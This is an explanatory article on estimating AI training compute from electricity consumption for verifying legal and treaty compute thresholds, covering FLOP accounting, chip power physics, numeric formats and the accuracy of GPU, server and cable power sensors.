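# Electricity consumption as a measure of AI training compute

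## What does it mean to estimate AI training compute from electricity?

Computer chips use electricity whenever they calculate, and training a large AI model takes a great deal of calculation. So an outsider who knows how much electricity a group of chips used can estimate how many calculations they did. Governments care about that number because some AI laws, and several proposals for international treaties, set thresholds for the computation used to train a single model. So far, governments mostly rely on developers to report this number themselves.

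### Operations, joules and watts

The usual unit for an amount of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. The speed of computation is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

Training produces a model by running data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and repeatedly making small changes to them to improve the network's predictions. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. Training compute is the total number of operations used in training.

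For language models there is a standard approximation, which *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions of AI training, uses as its baseline:

$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), and working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about twice as many operations. *Hugging Carbon* gives 5 to 8 as the typical range for the factor. With a factor of 6, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

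That formula counts model operations, which are the operations the training algorithm requires. The chips usually execute more. Memory is scarce, so developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them for the backward pass. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they execute about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, a third more. The operations the chips actually execute are called hardware operations, and the electricity powers all of them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) count hardware operations for this reason in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. A rule about training compute has to specify which count it uses, because an estimate from electricity gives hardware operations and must be adjusted down to get model operations.

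A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second. A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household bills, is what a 1,000-watt appliance uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. The open language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day during training, according to figures cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). That is an average draw of 150 kilowatts, or about 13 billion joules a day.

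### From joules to operations

The conversion is one line:

$$\text{operations} = \text{energy spent computing} \times \text{operations per joule}$$

People often quote the inverse of the last factor, energy per operation, in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). One picojoule per operation is the same as a trillion operations per joule.

Efficiency changes from moment to moment, so Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write the conversion as an integral over time: power at each instant, multiplied by the chip's efficiency at that instant, summed over the period. (Their formula labels the efficiency "OP per Watt", but the units only work if it means operations per joule.) Kimpson and colleagues start from the chip instead and write its power draw as

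$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t)$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ is the energy each one costs, and $P_0$ is everything that draws power without computing. Over a whole period, then, the number of operations is the total energy, minus the overhead, divided by the average cost of an operation.

For BLOOM, if all the electricity went into computing and each operation used 1 pJ, a day's electricity would be enough for $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. If each operation used 4 pJ, it would be enough for a quarter of that. The meter reading is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to choose between them.

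The energy used per operation is thus one of the unknowns hidden in the identity. It varies between chips and numeric formats, and Kimpson and colleagues point out that it also depends on the values in the calculation, where the data sit in memory and the supply voltage. An outside meter cannot reveal any of these factors, all of which the operator controls.

Another unknown is what the meter includes. Unlike a meter on a single chip, a meter at the building's supply also registers the electricity used by fans, pumps, network switches and ordinary processors. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier must estimate and subtract the consumption of each extra kind of equipment the meter covers, and each subtraction adds error. The verifier also can't measure this overhead once and subtract the same amount every time, because the operator decides how fast the fans run and what the idle chips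 do.

The last unknown is how much of the work was training. A meter records one total for everything, including training, inference, abandoned experiments and possibly non-AI work such as climate simulation. Thresholds also usually apply to a single model, but one building may be used to train several models in a year, and a developer may spread one training run over several buildings.

### Who wants the figure

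Regulators are the obvious users of training compute estimates. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required reports on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations. It also covered computing clusters with a capacity above $10^{20}$ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. A cluster running constantly at $10^{20}$ operations per second would take about eleven and a half days to reach $10^{26}$. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must then assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act allows for updates to the threshold but, as Ansari observes, has no formula for adjusting it automatically, while the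 compute used to train frontier models has been doubling about every six months.

Ansari mainly objects that these rules rest on self-reported numbers. The US, the EU and the UK (which relies on voluntary testing) have not set up any independent technical way to check that a developer's compute figure is accurate or that the developer has disclosed every relevant run.

The problem is worse between rival states, since each has little reason to accept the other's figures. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or limiting AI development by international agreement. Four do not set a threshold. The other four would ban training above limits from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP, and three of those would also require a licence or monitoring for runs above a lower threshold, the lowest of which is $10^{22}$ FLOP.

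The table below converts operation counts like these into electricity use. It assumes 1 pJ per operation, a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic, and leaves out all overhead.

| Threshold | Operations | Electricity at 1 pJ per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest threshold for licensing or monitoring in *How to Catch a GPU* | $10^{22}$ | 2.8 MWh |
| Lowest proposed ban | $10^{24}$ | 280 MWh |
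| EU AI Act presumption | $10^{25}$ | 2.8 GWh |
| US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | $10^{26}$ | 28 GWh |
| Highest proposed ban | $10^{27}$ | 280 GWh |

A megawatt-hour (MWh) is 1,000 kWh, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kWh. The top row is less electricity than BLOOM's training used in a day. A violation of that size would be very hard to detect in a large building's electricity bill, but one the size of the bottom row would be a substantial industrial load.

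Some people who want to estimate training compute have no access to the data center. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) imagine a government that obtains another country's grid data by espionage, or places its own devices to measure activity on the grid. They cite a precedent from economics, where researchers compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth and suggested that the growth figures were too high. Analysts who study emissions can use the same relationship between energy and compute in reverse, starting with an estimate of a model's training compute to calculate the energy it probably took.

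### How the proposal developed

Much of the later work on checking training compute builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). The paper describes a "Prover" that trains models and wants to show that it follows the rules, and a "Verifier" that checks. These could be a company and its government, or two states. The design relies on the chips rather than on electricity meters. Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, would save a fingerprint of the model's parameters at random moments. Inspectors would later sample some chips and compare their fingerprints with the developer's training records. Shavit calculated that if there were ten million chips and each inspector could check a thousand a year, about 232 inspectors could catch a $10^{25}$ FLOP run anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability.

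The firmware is vulnerable to tampering because the Prover possesses the hardware it runs on. Shavit concedes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat the mechanisms it uses to prove what software it runs, and proposes inspecting chips for signs of tampering. Many chips already in use also lack the security features the scheme needs.

In principle, an electricity meter avoids both difficulties. In August 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed energy monitoring among ten ways to verify an agreement. They wrote that a reasonably accurate measurement of the energy reaching a data centre should give a reasonable approximation of the FLOP completed there. They added that such coarse measurements might detect only large violations and that converting energy to FLOP needed more research.

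In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) made power readings part of a larger procedure called compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips did, and the verifier checks the declarations and works out whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a forbidden training run. They thought that recognising what chips are doing from their power draw was "likely difficult" against a well-resourced state. They also noted that an operator could hide work by attributing it to recomputation, the repeated operations of a declared run. A reading of zero needs hardly any interpretation, because chips that draw no power are not training anything. Scher and Thiergart judged that a verifier could check a complete shutdown this way within a year, provided that it also knew about backup generators.

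Baker and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version of the idea. They write that there is "no simple way" to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside, which can be anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of its theoretical maximum. They still describe several ways a verifier could account for computation. The verifier can count the hours that chips were active and assume that the declared work ran efficiently, so that unexplained hours stand out. It can compare the pattern of power draw with the pattern the declared work should produce. Or it can estimate hardware operations from the energy, using the identity above, and limit how many hardware operations the operator may claim for each model operation. Each method still needs separate proof that the declared work ran, for instance from repeating random pieces of it on computers that both sides trust.

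By April 2026, Ansari had sorted twenty hardware mechanisms according to how ready they were. Ansari classed power monitoring as ready to deploy for coarse detection, but found no published study of its false alarm rate. On-chip counters that tally operations for a regulator still needed research. Ansari cites one estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

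Counters that record computation directly would be better instruments than electricity meters if they could be trusted. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which a dedicated processor beside each AI chip would attach a receipt to every intermediate result. The receipt would record how much computation had gone into that result and would be passed along with the data. The final receipts would give the compute used for one particular model, which an electricity meter cannot do.

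The meter's advantage is that it sits outside the chip. Readings from a chip's own sensors pass through silicon that the operator controls, and Kimpson and colleagues note that the tamper-resistant versions a verifier would want do not exist yet. A separate meter can be added to equipment that is already running, and its makers can design it for security from the start, using suppliers the verifier trusts. It also works without access to the operator's code or model parameters, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. However, a meter is less precise, and Baker and colleagues think outside sensors suit situations where it does not matter much if a small fraction of the computing goes undeclared.

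### How much, and of what kind

Kimpson and colleagues deliberately address only how much computation ran, not whether it was training. An energy total is direct evidence of the amount, but it carries almost no information about the kind of computation, because training and inference consist of the same basic arithmetic. To tell them apart, a verifier needs more evidence, such as how power use changes over time, the traffic between chips, or the code.

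Sometimes the amount of electricity used is enough to rule out a large training run. Suppose a building used 200 MWh in a year, and the verifier is confident that the meter recorded all of it and that no chip inside can do more than 10 trillion operations per joule (ten times better than the table assumes). Then at most $7.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations ran there that year, so the verifier can conclude, without knowing what the chips were doing, that nobody carried out a $10^{25}$ FLOP training run entirely inside that building in that time.

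A building that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 GWh. If all of that went into computing at 1 pJ per operation, it would be enough for about $3 \times 10^{27}$ operations, some 300 times the EU's figure. Those operations might include several very large training runs, or they might all have gone to answering users' questions.

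## Why does the same number of operations cost different amounts of energy?

The energy real chips use per operation can be far from the 1 pJ assumed in these calculations. Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI training), and measured between 0.79 and 19.5 pJ per operation. Energy per operation can therefore vary 25-fold even on one chip doing one kind of calculation, and assuming the wrong value could make the estimated operation count wrong by the same factor.

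### The chip power law

Modern chips use CMOS logic, in which pairs of transistors connect each wire either to the supply voltage or to ground. The wire and the transistors attached to it behave like a small capacitor. When a bit changes from 0 to 1, the supply charges the capacitor, and when the bit changes back, the charge drains to ground. One such round trip turns an amount of energy equal to the capacitance times the square of the voltage into heat. A bit that stays the same costs almost nothing. Adding this up over the whole chip gives the power law:

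$$P = \alpha C V^2 f + P_{\text{static}}$$

- $P$ is the chip's power draw in watts.
- $C$ is the total capacitance of its logic, in farads.
- $\alpha$, the activity factor, is the fraction of that capacitance that switches in one clock cycle.
- $V$ is the supply voltage.
- $f$ is the clock frequency, in cycles per second.
- $P_{\text{static}}$ is the power that flows whether or not anything switches, such as current leaking through transistors that are nominally off.

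If the chip completes $N$ operations per cycle, it does $F = Nf$ operations per second. Dividing the switching term by that rate gives the energy per operation:

$$r = \frac{\alpha C V^2 f}{N f} = \alpha\,\frac{C}{N}\,V^2$$

The switching energy per operation depends on the voltage and on the capacitance that has to switch for each operation. The clock frequency cancels out because a faster clock raises the switching power and the operation rate in the same proportion.

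The clock still matters indirectly, for two reasons. A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock, so $V$ tends to rise with $f$. And static power flows for as long as the job lasts, so slow work uses more of it. With the overhead $P_0$ included, the average energy per operation is

$$\frac{P}{F} = r + \frac{P_0}{F}$$

If the baseline power $P_0$ is 80 watts, which is plausible for an A100, it adds 0.32 pJ to each operation at 250 trillion operations per second. At 25 trillion per second it adds 3.2 pJ, which is more than the total energy the same chip uses per 16-bit operation when it is busy.

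A quoted "energy per operation" can be an average or a marginal figure. Kimpson and colleagues measured the marginal energy by adding 8-bit multiplications of zeros to a fixed ten-second window that was otherwise partly idle. Each extra operation added 0.53 pJ. Dividing total energy by total operations for the same multiplications gave 0.26 pJ more, because the average includes a share of the baseline energy use. The average is needed to convert a whole meter reading into operations, and the marginal figure to estimate how much a little extra work would raise the reading.

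### Numeric format

To find out how much each factor matters, Kimpson and colleagues tested 60 combinations of five numeric formats, six kinds of values and two memory arrangements. Each run multiplied matrices with 2,048 rows and columns, which takes about 17 billion operations regardless of the format or the values. They read the energy from the chip's counter over windows of about 1.5 seconds. For each factor, they held the other two fixed, divided the highest energy reading by the lowest, and took the median of those ratios.

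| Factor | What varied | Highest cost ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric format | 32-bit floating point (FP32) down to 8-bit integers (INT8) | 13.5 |
| Values | All zeros up to patterns in which every bit flips | 1.88 |
| Location of data | On-chip cache or the GPU's main memory | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | Not varied; ±10% assumed | about 1.5 |

The three measured factors multiply to 26.5, close to the 24.8-fold difference between the most and least energy-intensive of the 60 combinations. Dividing the power law into separate factors therefore works fairly well, at least for this chip and this calculation.

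Number format matters most because shorter numbers need fewer wires and smaller multiplying circuits, so less capacitance switches per operation. But the 13.5 figure also reflects different hardware, because the A100 does FP32 arithmetic on its general-purpose cores, while the other formats in the test ran on tensor cores, which are built for matrix multiplication. The A100's published peak is 19.5 trillion operations per second for FP32 and 624 trillion for INT8.

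Power differs much less between formats than energy per operation does, because the chip does lower-precision operations faster. At the peak FP32 rate, 19.5 pJ per operation comes to 380 watts. At the fastest INT8 rate in the experiments, 308 trillion operations per second, 0.79 pJ per operation comes to about 240 watts. The chip therefore does 16 times as many operations per second in INT8 while using less power. *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (Gregersen, Patel and Choukse, 2024) reports a similar pattern with random numbers. Power was similar in all the formats, so the energy for one matrix multiplication tracked the time it took.

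A verifier can't assume that training uses one format. Developers have long trained models in 16-bit formats, with some steps in FP32, but *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes training software that can do many of its large multiplications in MXFP8, an 8-bit floating-point format.

### The values being multiplied

The activity factor $\alpha$ depends on the data. A circuit that multiplies one pair of numbers after another uses energy to flip the bits that differ between one pair and the next. If the numbers don't change, few bits flip.

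Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues showed this on A100s in Perlmutter, a US supercomputer, in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022). They multiplied pairs of matrices with 16,384 rows and columns in 64-bit arithmetic. Each multiplication takes $2 \times 16{,}384^3$, or 8.8 trillion, operations. In one case all the elements of a matrix had the same value, and in the other they were random. The times and energies below are calculated from the power and speed they measured.

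| | Identical values | Random values |
|---|---|---|
| Average power | 239 W | 398 W |
| Operations per second | 19.4 trillion | 18.6 trillion |
| Time for one multiplication | 0.45 s | 0.47 s |
| Energy for one multiplication | 108 J | 188 J |
| Energy per operation | 12.3 pJ | 21.4 pJ |

The random matrices drew 67% more power and took slightly longer, so they used 74% more energy. A verifier who calibrated on random numbers and then read 108 joules from the meter would divide by 21.4 pJ per operation and get 5.1 trillion operations, 42% below the true count.

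Identical values are an extreme case, and zeros alone don't guarantee lower power use. Bhalachandra and colleagues also filled matrices half with zeros and half with random numbers. When the two were finely mixed, the chip drew as much power as it did for fully random matrices. It drew less when the random numbers were grouped in large blocks. The order in which values reach the circuit matters more than the values themselves. The effect was smaller on an ordinary processor, a 64-core AMD chip, which drew 19% more power with random values.

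Gregersen and colleagues tested more kinds of data on a rented A100, using 2,048-row matrices in four formats and averaging each setting over ten random seeds. Changing the data changed the power by up to 38%, while the running time stayed constant to within microseconds. The spread of the random values made little difference. Sorting them, drawing them from a small set, or setting some to zero all lowered the power, although adding zeros to matrices that were already sorted could raise it. They repeated four of the experiments on an H100, from NVIDIA's later Hopper generation, and on the older V100, and found consistent trends. They proposed that bit flips explain the differences in power, but the correlation was imperfect and they had not yet tested the cause directly.

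Honest training would probably not span this whole range. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, operations on normally distributed random numbers, which stood in for the data in a real workload, used about as much energy as operations on a pattern designed to flip every bit. Operations on zeros used a little over half as much. If real training data resemble the random numbers, most of the 1.88-fold range lies below the energy use of ordinary work.

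The energy used per operation could still change during a job. Bhalachandra and colleagues point out that values that start at zero may become effectively random as a calculation proceeds, which would raise the power draw without changing the operation rate. Operators also have a legitimate reason to reduce the energy per operation, which is to save power. Gregersen and colleagues suggest doing this by rearranging a model's parameters in ways that leave its results unchanged.

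### Moving data

Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch them. Fetching a number from the GPU's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the chip, according to figures from the engineer Mark Horowitz that Kimpson and colleagues cite. But moving the data from cache to main memory changed their result by only 4%.

The energy used per operation depends on how much a chip reuses the data it fetches from memory. Multiplying two 2,048-row matrices in a 16-bit format takes about a thousand operations for every byte of input, so even a fetch that uses a lot of energy adds little to each operation. When a language model generates text for one user, it is roughly multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers. Each parameter then takes part in only two operations, which is one operation per byte with 16-bit parameters. Engineers call such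 work memory-bound, because the arithmetic units are idle most of the time until data arrives. The memory still draws power and the chip still leaks current during that time, so each operation uses more energy.

*Analyzing GPU Energy Consumption in Data Movement and Storage* (Delestrac, Miquel and colleagues, 2024) estimated the energy needed to access each level of memory on an A100, using small programs that did little besides read or write data. It then applied those estimates to larger workloads, including a training step of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Data movement accounted for up to 84% of the energy above the static level, and main memory was the largest contributor. This is consistent with the 4% because the 84% includes movement within the chip, which both arrangements in the matrix test required, and is the highest figure across several workloads.

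Even programs that do the same calculation can use memory well or badly. In *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, Vamja, Ray and colleagues (2025) ran ten FP32 matrix multiplication programs, from naive to highly optimised, on a V100 with its clock fixed. The naive version used 1% to 5% of the chip's FP32 capacity and drew 60 to 120 watts. The best versions used up to 80% and drew up to 200 watts, so they did up to 16 times as much arithmetic per second for less than twice the power. Within each program, power rose linearly with arithmetic activity, as the power law predicts, but the slope differed between programs.

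The energy use of mixed workloads is even harder to predict. When Vamja and colleagues ran 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic together, the chip drew much less power than they had predicted from separate runs. Part of that gap may come from counting baseline power twice, once for each type of arithmetic.

Real model code also uses more energy per operation than the simplest test cases. Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted it to run mostly in INT8 and fed it real text. The marginal energy was 2.54 pJ per operation in one configuration and 3.21 pJ in another, compared with 0.53 pJ for INT8 multiplications of zeros. The use of real values instead of zeros, the steps that stayed in a 16-bit format and the extra memory traffic could all have contributed, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

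Like waiting for memory, communication between chips uses energy without performing floating-point operations. Large training runs split the work over many GPUs, which must regularly exchange intermediate results and the adjustments they have calculated, and the links and memory draw power during each exchange. Developers try to hide the delay by calculating and communicating at the same time, but Tao and colleagues found that this overlap can slow the calculations by more than the time it saves. Any slowdown also spreads the baseline power over fewer operations per second.

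### Voltage and power limits

Energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues assume that a chip's voltage can move about 10% either side of its normal value, which changes the energy per operation by a factor of $(1.1/0.9)^2 \approx 1.5$. They could not measure this factor because the cluster they used did not let them set the clock speed, and the chip kept it within 3% of one value throughout. Their estimate is the least well-supported number in the table, and an operator with full control of the chip might achieve a wider range.

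NVIDIA's *Energy Efficiency GTC* (2024), a slide deck that includes H100 measurements at different clock speeds, reports that the highest clock speed gives the best performance but not the lowest energy use. Each application has its own most efficient frequency. In the formula for average energy, lowering the clock speed allows a lower voltage and reduces $r$, but the job takes longer and $P_0/F$ grows. The slides add that the rest of the server draws enough power to change which frequency is most efficient. Finishing sooner saves more energy when the baseline power is larger.

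Chips also change their own clock speed. When a GPU reaches its power limit, it slows down until its power draw is back within the limit. Tao and colleagues pushed NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation B300s to this limit with very large matrix multiplications. As they changed the shapes of the matrices, the median clock speed fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz and the median computing speed from 1,366 to 1,163 trillion operations per second. If the power stayed at the limit, each operation used about 17% more energy at the lower speed, though a power meter would have shown no change.

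A power limit can also make a chip slow down, so that operations that would have drawn more power take longer instead. On a B300, Tao and colleagues found that a set of multiplications took 31.1 milliseconds with ordinary random weights and 18.9 milliseconds with zeros, or 39% less. A single large multiplication took 21% less time with zeros. The result comes from one run of five timed repetitions. They did not record power or clock speed, so they can't say whether the power limit was the cause.

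This explanation would fit the earlier results, though. Gregersen and colleagues chose matrices small enough that their A100 would not consistently slow down, and found that power changed but running time did not. On Perlmutter, computation with the random matrices brought an A100 to within 2 watts of its 400-watt rating and ran 4% slower than with the identical ones. A steady power reading at the limit is therefore poor evidence for a verifier that the rate of computation is steady.

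Two chips of the same model also differ slightly in power use because manufacturing is not perfectly uniform. Bhalachandra and colleagues found less than 2% variation in power between three nodes of Perlmutter, though earlier studies they cite found up to 20% between processors. Gregersen and colleagues saw power shift by up to 10 watts on a 300-watt card when their cloud provider moved them to another machine. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their main measurements on three more A100s, the energy figures agreed to within 2–3%. Independent differences of this size would largely average out over thousands of chips.

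Knowing the format removes most of the uncertainty. The remaining factors for values, location and voltage multiply to about 3 if all three reach their extremes together. That threefold range still limits how much hidden work one can rule out with a meter. It applies only to well-optimised matrix multiplication on an A100, and memory-bound work would widen it.

### How low can the energy per operation go?

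Physics sets a minimum for ordinary computing. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

of energy as heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this comes to about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. One picojoule would cover some 350 million erasures.

The number of bits that an operation erases depends on the circuit. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, Landauer's limit would allow $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in the rescinded US order, for about 80 kWh, roughly the capacity of a large electric car's battery. At 1 pJ per operation, the same number would take 28 GWh. Computers that never erase information could in principle go below the limit, but present AI chips do not work that way. The limit is therefore too loose to be useful as a ceiling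 on what an operator could have computed.

Practical limits keep the energy use of present transistors far above the theoretical minimum. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts of control voltage to cut its leakage current tenfold, so making the "off" current 100,000 times smaller than the "on" current takes at least 0.3 volts. Chips run well above that, near 1 volt, because at low voltages transistors switch slowly and small manufacturing differences start to cause errors. A slower chip also leaks for longer during each operation, which offsets some of the energy saved by lowering the voltage.

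Wires also keep the energy per operation far above Landauer's limit. A micrometre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of roughly 0.2 femtofarads ($2 \times 10^{-16}$ farads). Charging it to 0.8 volts and discharging it uses about $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$ joules, which is about 45,000 times Landauer's limit for a bit, and every operation has to move many bits over many micrometres.

Redesigning the arithmetic circuits alone would improve a chip's energy efficiency only modestly. Bhalachandra and colleagues attributed about 40% of the A100's power in their test to switching along the path from memory to the arithmetic units. Eliminating all of that switching power, with the same manufacturing process, would allow less than 1.7 times as many 64-bit operations per joule. Larger gains have to come from better manufacturing or shorter number formats, so a verifier estimating a realistic upper limit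 on operations per joule has to start from the best chips the operator could have obtained.

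## How is the electricity measured, from the chip to the grid connection?

An AI chip gets its electricity through a chain of equipment. The utility's line enters the building, distribution panels divide the supply among racks (cabinets of servers), power supplies turn the grid's alternating current (AC) into direct current (DC), and cables or circuit boards carry the DC to the chips. An operator or a verifier can put a meter at any point in that chain. A meter further from the chip covers more equipment and usually gives readings less often.

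| Measuring point | What the reading includes | Typical time between readings | Who controls the readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own sensor | The chip, its memory and the rest of its circuit board | 0.02 to 0.1 seconds | Operator |
| Server management controller | The whole server | 1 second or longer | Operator |
| Probe on a supply cable | Whatever the cable feeds, often one chip's board | As little as a ten-millionth of a second | Whoever fits it |
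| Rack power unit | Every server and switch in the rack | Seconds to a minute | Operator |
| Utility meter | The whole building, including cooling | 15 minutes to an hour | Utility |

### The chip's own sensor

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs measure their power with a shunt resistor, which has a very low, known resistance and carries the supply current. The voltage across it is proportional to the current, and current times supply voltage gives power. Software reads the result from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), either directly or through the command-line program nvidia-smi.

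The sensor comes with the chip, so it doesn't have to be installed separately, and reading it adds almost no overhead. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, polled nine NVML signals once a second, including power, temperature and clock speed, without measurably slowing the work. They cite another method, based on detailed performance counters, that adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

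NVML also has a counter that adds up the energy used, in thousandths of a joule. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, relied on this counter for H100 and H200 GPUs because their power reading was averaged over one second, which is too long to capture short bursts of work. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that data-centre cards have the counter but most workstation and consumer cards don't. The software used in that work labels each energy figure with the mechanism that produced it and never accepts zero as a measurement, because a broken counter would otherwise make a run look more efficient than it was.

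Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) report the most thorough independent test of these readings in *Part-time Power Measurements*. They examined more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs from 12 generations and checked the readings of about 20 against an external meter. NVIDIA's documentation put the error at no more than 5 watts, but they found that it grew with power. For most cards it stayed within about 5% of the reading, or up to about 35 watts on a chip drawing 700 watts. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's documentation now gives the error as 5%.

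For any one card, though, the reading was almost perfectly linear in the true power, so a verifier who compares a card with a good meter once can correct its later readings. The readings are also repeatable. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), measurements of the same training work, taken at widely separated times, typically varied by 0.35% to 1.66% on five NVIDIA GPU models. On two of those models, the reading also tracked an external meter on the whole machine, with a constant gap for the power used by the rest of the equipment.

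Yang and colleagues found a larger problem with the timing of the readings. An A100 gives a new power reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading is an average over only 25 of them, so whatever the chip does in the other 75 is not measured. The same program, lasting about a third of a second, produced readings anywhere from 80 to 200 watts. On the H100, the "instant" reading also covers 25 milliseconds in every 100, while the default reading is an average over a second. The GH200, which combines a GPU with an ordinary processor, covers 20 milliseconds in every 100 for the GPU and 10 for the processor. Its "instant" GPU reading also includes the processor's power.

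This usually matters less the longer a job runs. When Yang and colleagues ran nine ordinary programs and used the readings as reported, the energy figures were wrong by 39% on average and by up to 70%. Repeating each program, staggering the repetitions and discarding the warm-up period cut the average error to 4.9%, which is about what the resistor alone would cause. A week of training gives the sensor about six million windows, so the missed time should average out too, unless the work rises and falls in step with the sensor's 100-millisecond cycle. The sensor then measures the same phase of the work each time. In a test with such a load, the error had a standard deviation of up to 30%.

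Measuring for longer doesn't reduce the resistor's error. The errors may partly cancel across thousands of cards, but Yang and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed, and it won't happen if a whole batch of resistors is off in the same direction.

Later work on the H100 found a fault in how software collects the readings. For *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) trained 500 image-recognition networks on one GPU of a four-H100 server and put a calibrated meter on the server's power supplies. The energy figures from nvidia-smi had a correlation of only 0.64 with the meter's for single passes through the training data, but 0.99 for complete training runs. In 39% of the passes, the software collected ten samples or fewer in an average of 11.8 seconds, when it should have collected more than a hundred. In a smaller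 follow-up, reading NVML directly raised the correlation for single passes to 0.99. Correlation only shows that two readings rise and fall together, so a sensor that always reads 5% low could have an equally high correlation.

There is less evidence on the accuracy of the power sensors in NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. Yang and colleagues tested none of these chips. Rahman and Tajdari compared power readings from a consumer Blackwell card, the RTX 5080, with those from a smart plug, but the plug measured the entire desktop computer. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) measured clock speed and matrix-unit activity on the GB200, a data-centre Blackwell chip, but not power. Taking these readings every 5 to 30 seconds instead of every second made no material difference when the period under study lasted at least several minutes, which is encouraging for long training runs.

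Rahman and Tajdari simply assume that some future hardware protection would stop the operator from forging any of these readings.

### The server's own meter

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff monitor and restart the machine over a network. It usually measures power at the server's power supply, so its readings include the processors, memory, fans and network cards as well as the GPUs. It normally needs no extra equipment and provides readings at most once a second.

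A good accuracy rating doesn't guarantee good energy figures at that rate. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) cites tests in which Dell's version had severe aliasing errors despite a documented accuracy of 1%. Aliasing happens when a meter samples too slowly to capture a changing signal. Suppose a server alternates between drawing 8 kilowatts for half a second and 4 kilowatts for the next half second. A meter that takes one instantaneous sample a second could record 8 kilowatts every time, a third above the true average, even if each sample were perfect.

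Adding up the chips' own readings cannot replace a server meter, because the total misses some of the server's power. In Kocher and colleagues' server, the readings for the GPUs, processors and memory missed 783 watts at idle and 941 watts during a stress test on the processors and memory. By calibrating for the missing power and estimating the expected load, Kocher and colleagues cut the largest error of a popular energy-tracking tool from 10.3% to 6.6%. But *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) found much larger errors for language models spread over several GPUs. Predictions of the whole system's energy from NVML readings had average errors of 28.5% to 44.2%, depending on the model.

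### Probes on the supply cable

A probe on the cable that feeds a GPU measures power close to the chip without relying on the chip's software. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source design that measures current and voltage 20,000 times a second. Its current sensor uses the Hall effect, in which a magnetic field produces a voltage across a conductor, so it responds to steady currents as well as changing ones. Its theoretical worst-case error is 5 watts for a 12-volt, 20-amp cable.

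The parts for a complete unit cost less than €100. Comparable commercial devices range from $60 to €975. At €100 a chip, the parts for 10,000 chips would cost €1 million, whereas 10,000 H100s would cost $300 million at the price Baker and colleagues use, $30,000 each.

Power sensors for individual chips are harder to install than to buy. A GPU on a plug-in card can draw up to 75 watts through its slot as well as power from one or more cables, so van der Vlugt and colleagues insert an adapter under the card to measure both. Many GPUs in large training clusters are instead modules mounted on a shared board, with no separate cable to clamp a sensor around. Baker and colleagues expect that measuring such chips individually may require redesigning the server to put a small circuit between each chip and its power supply.

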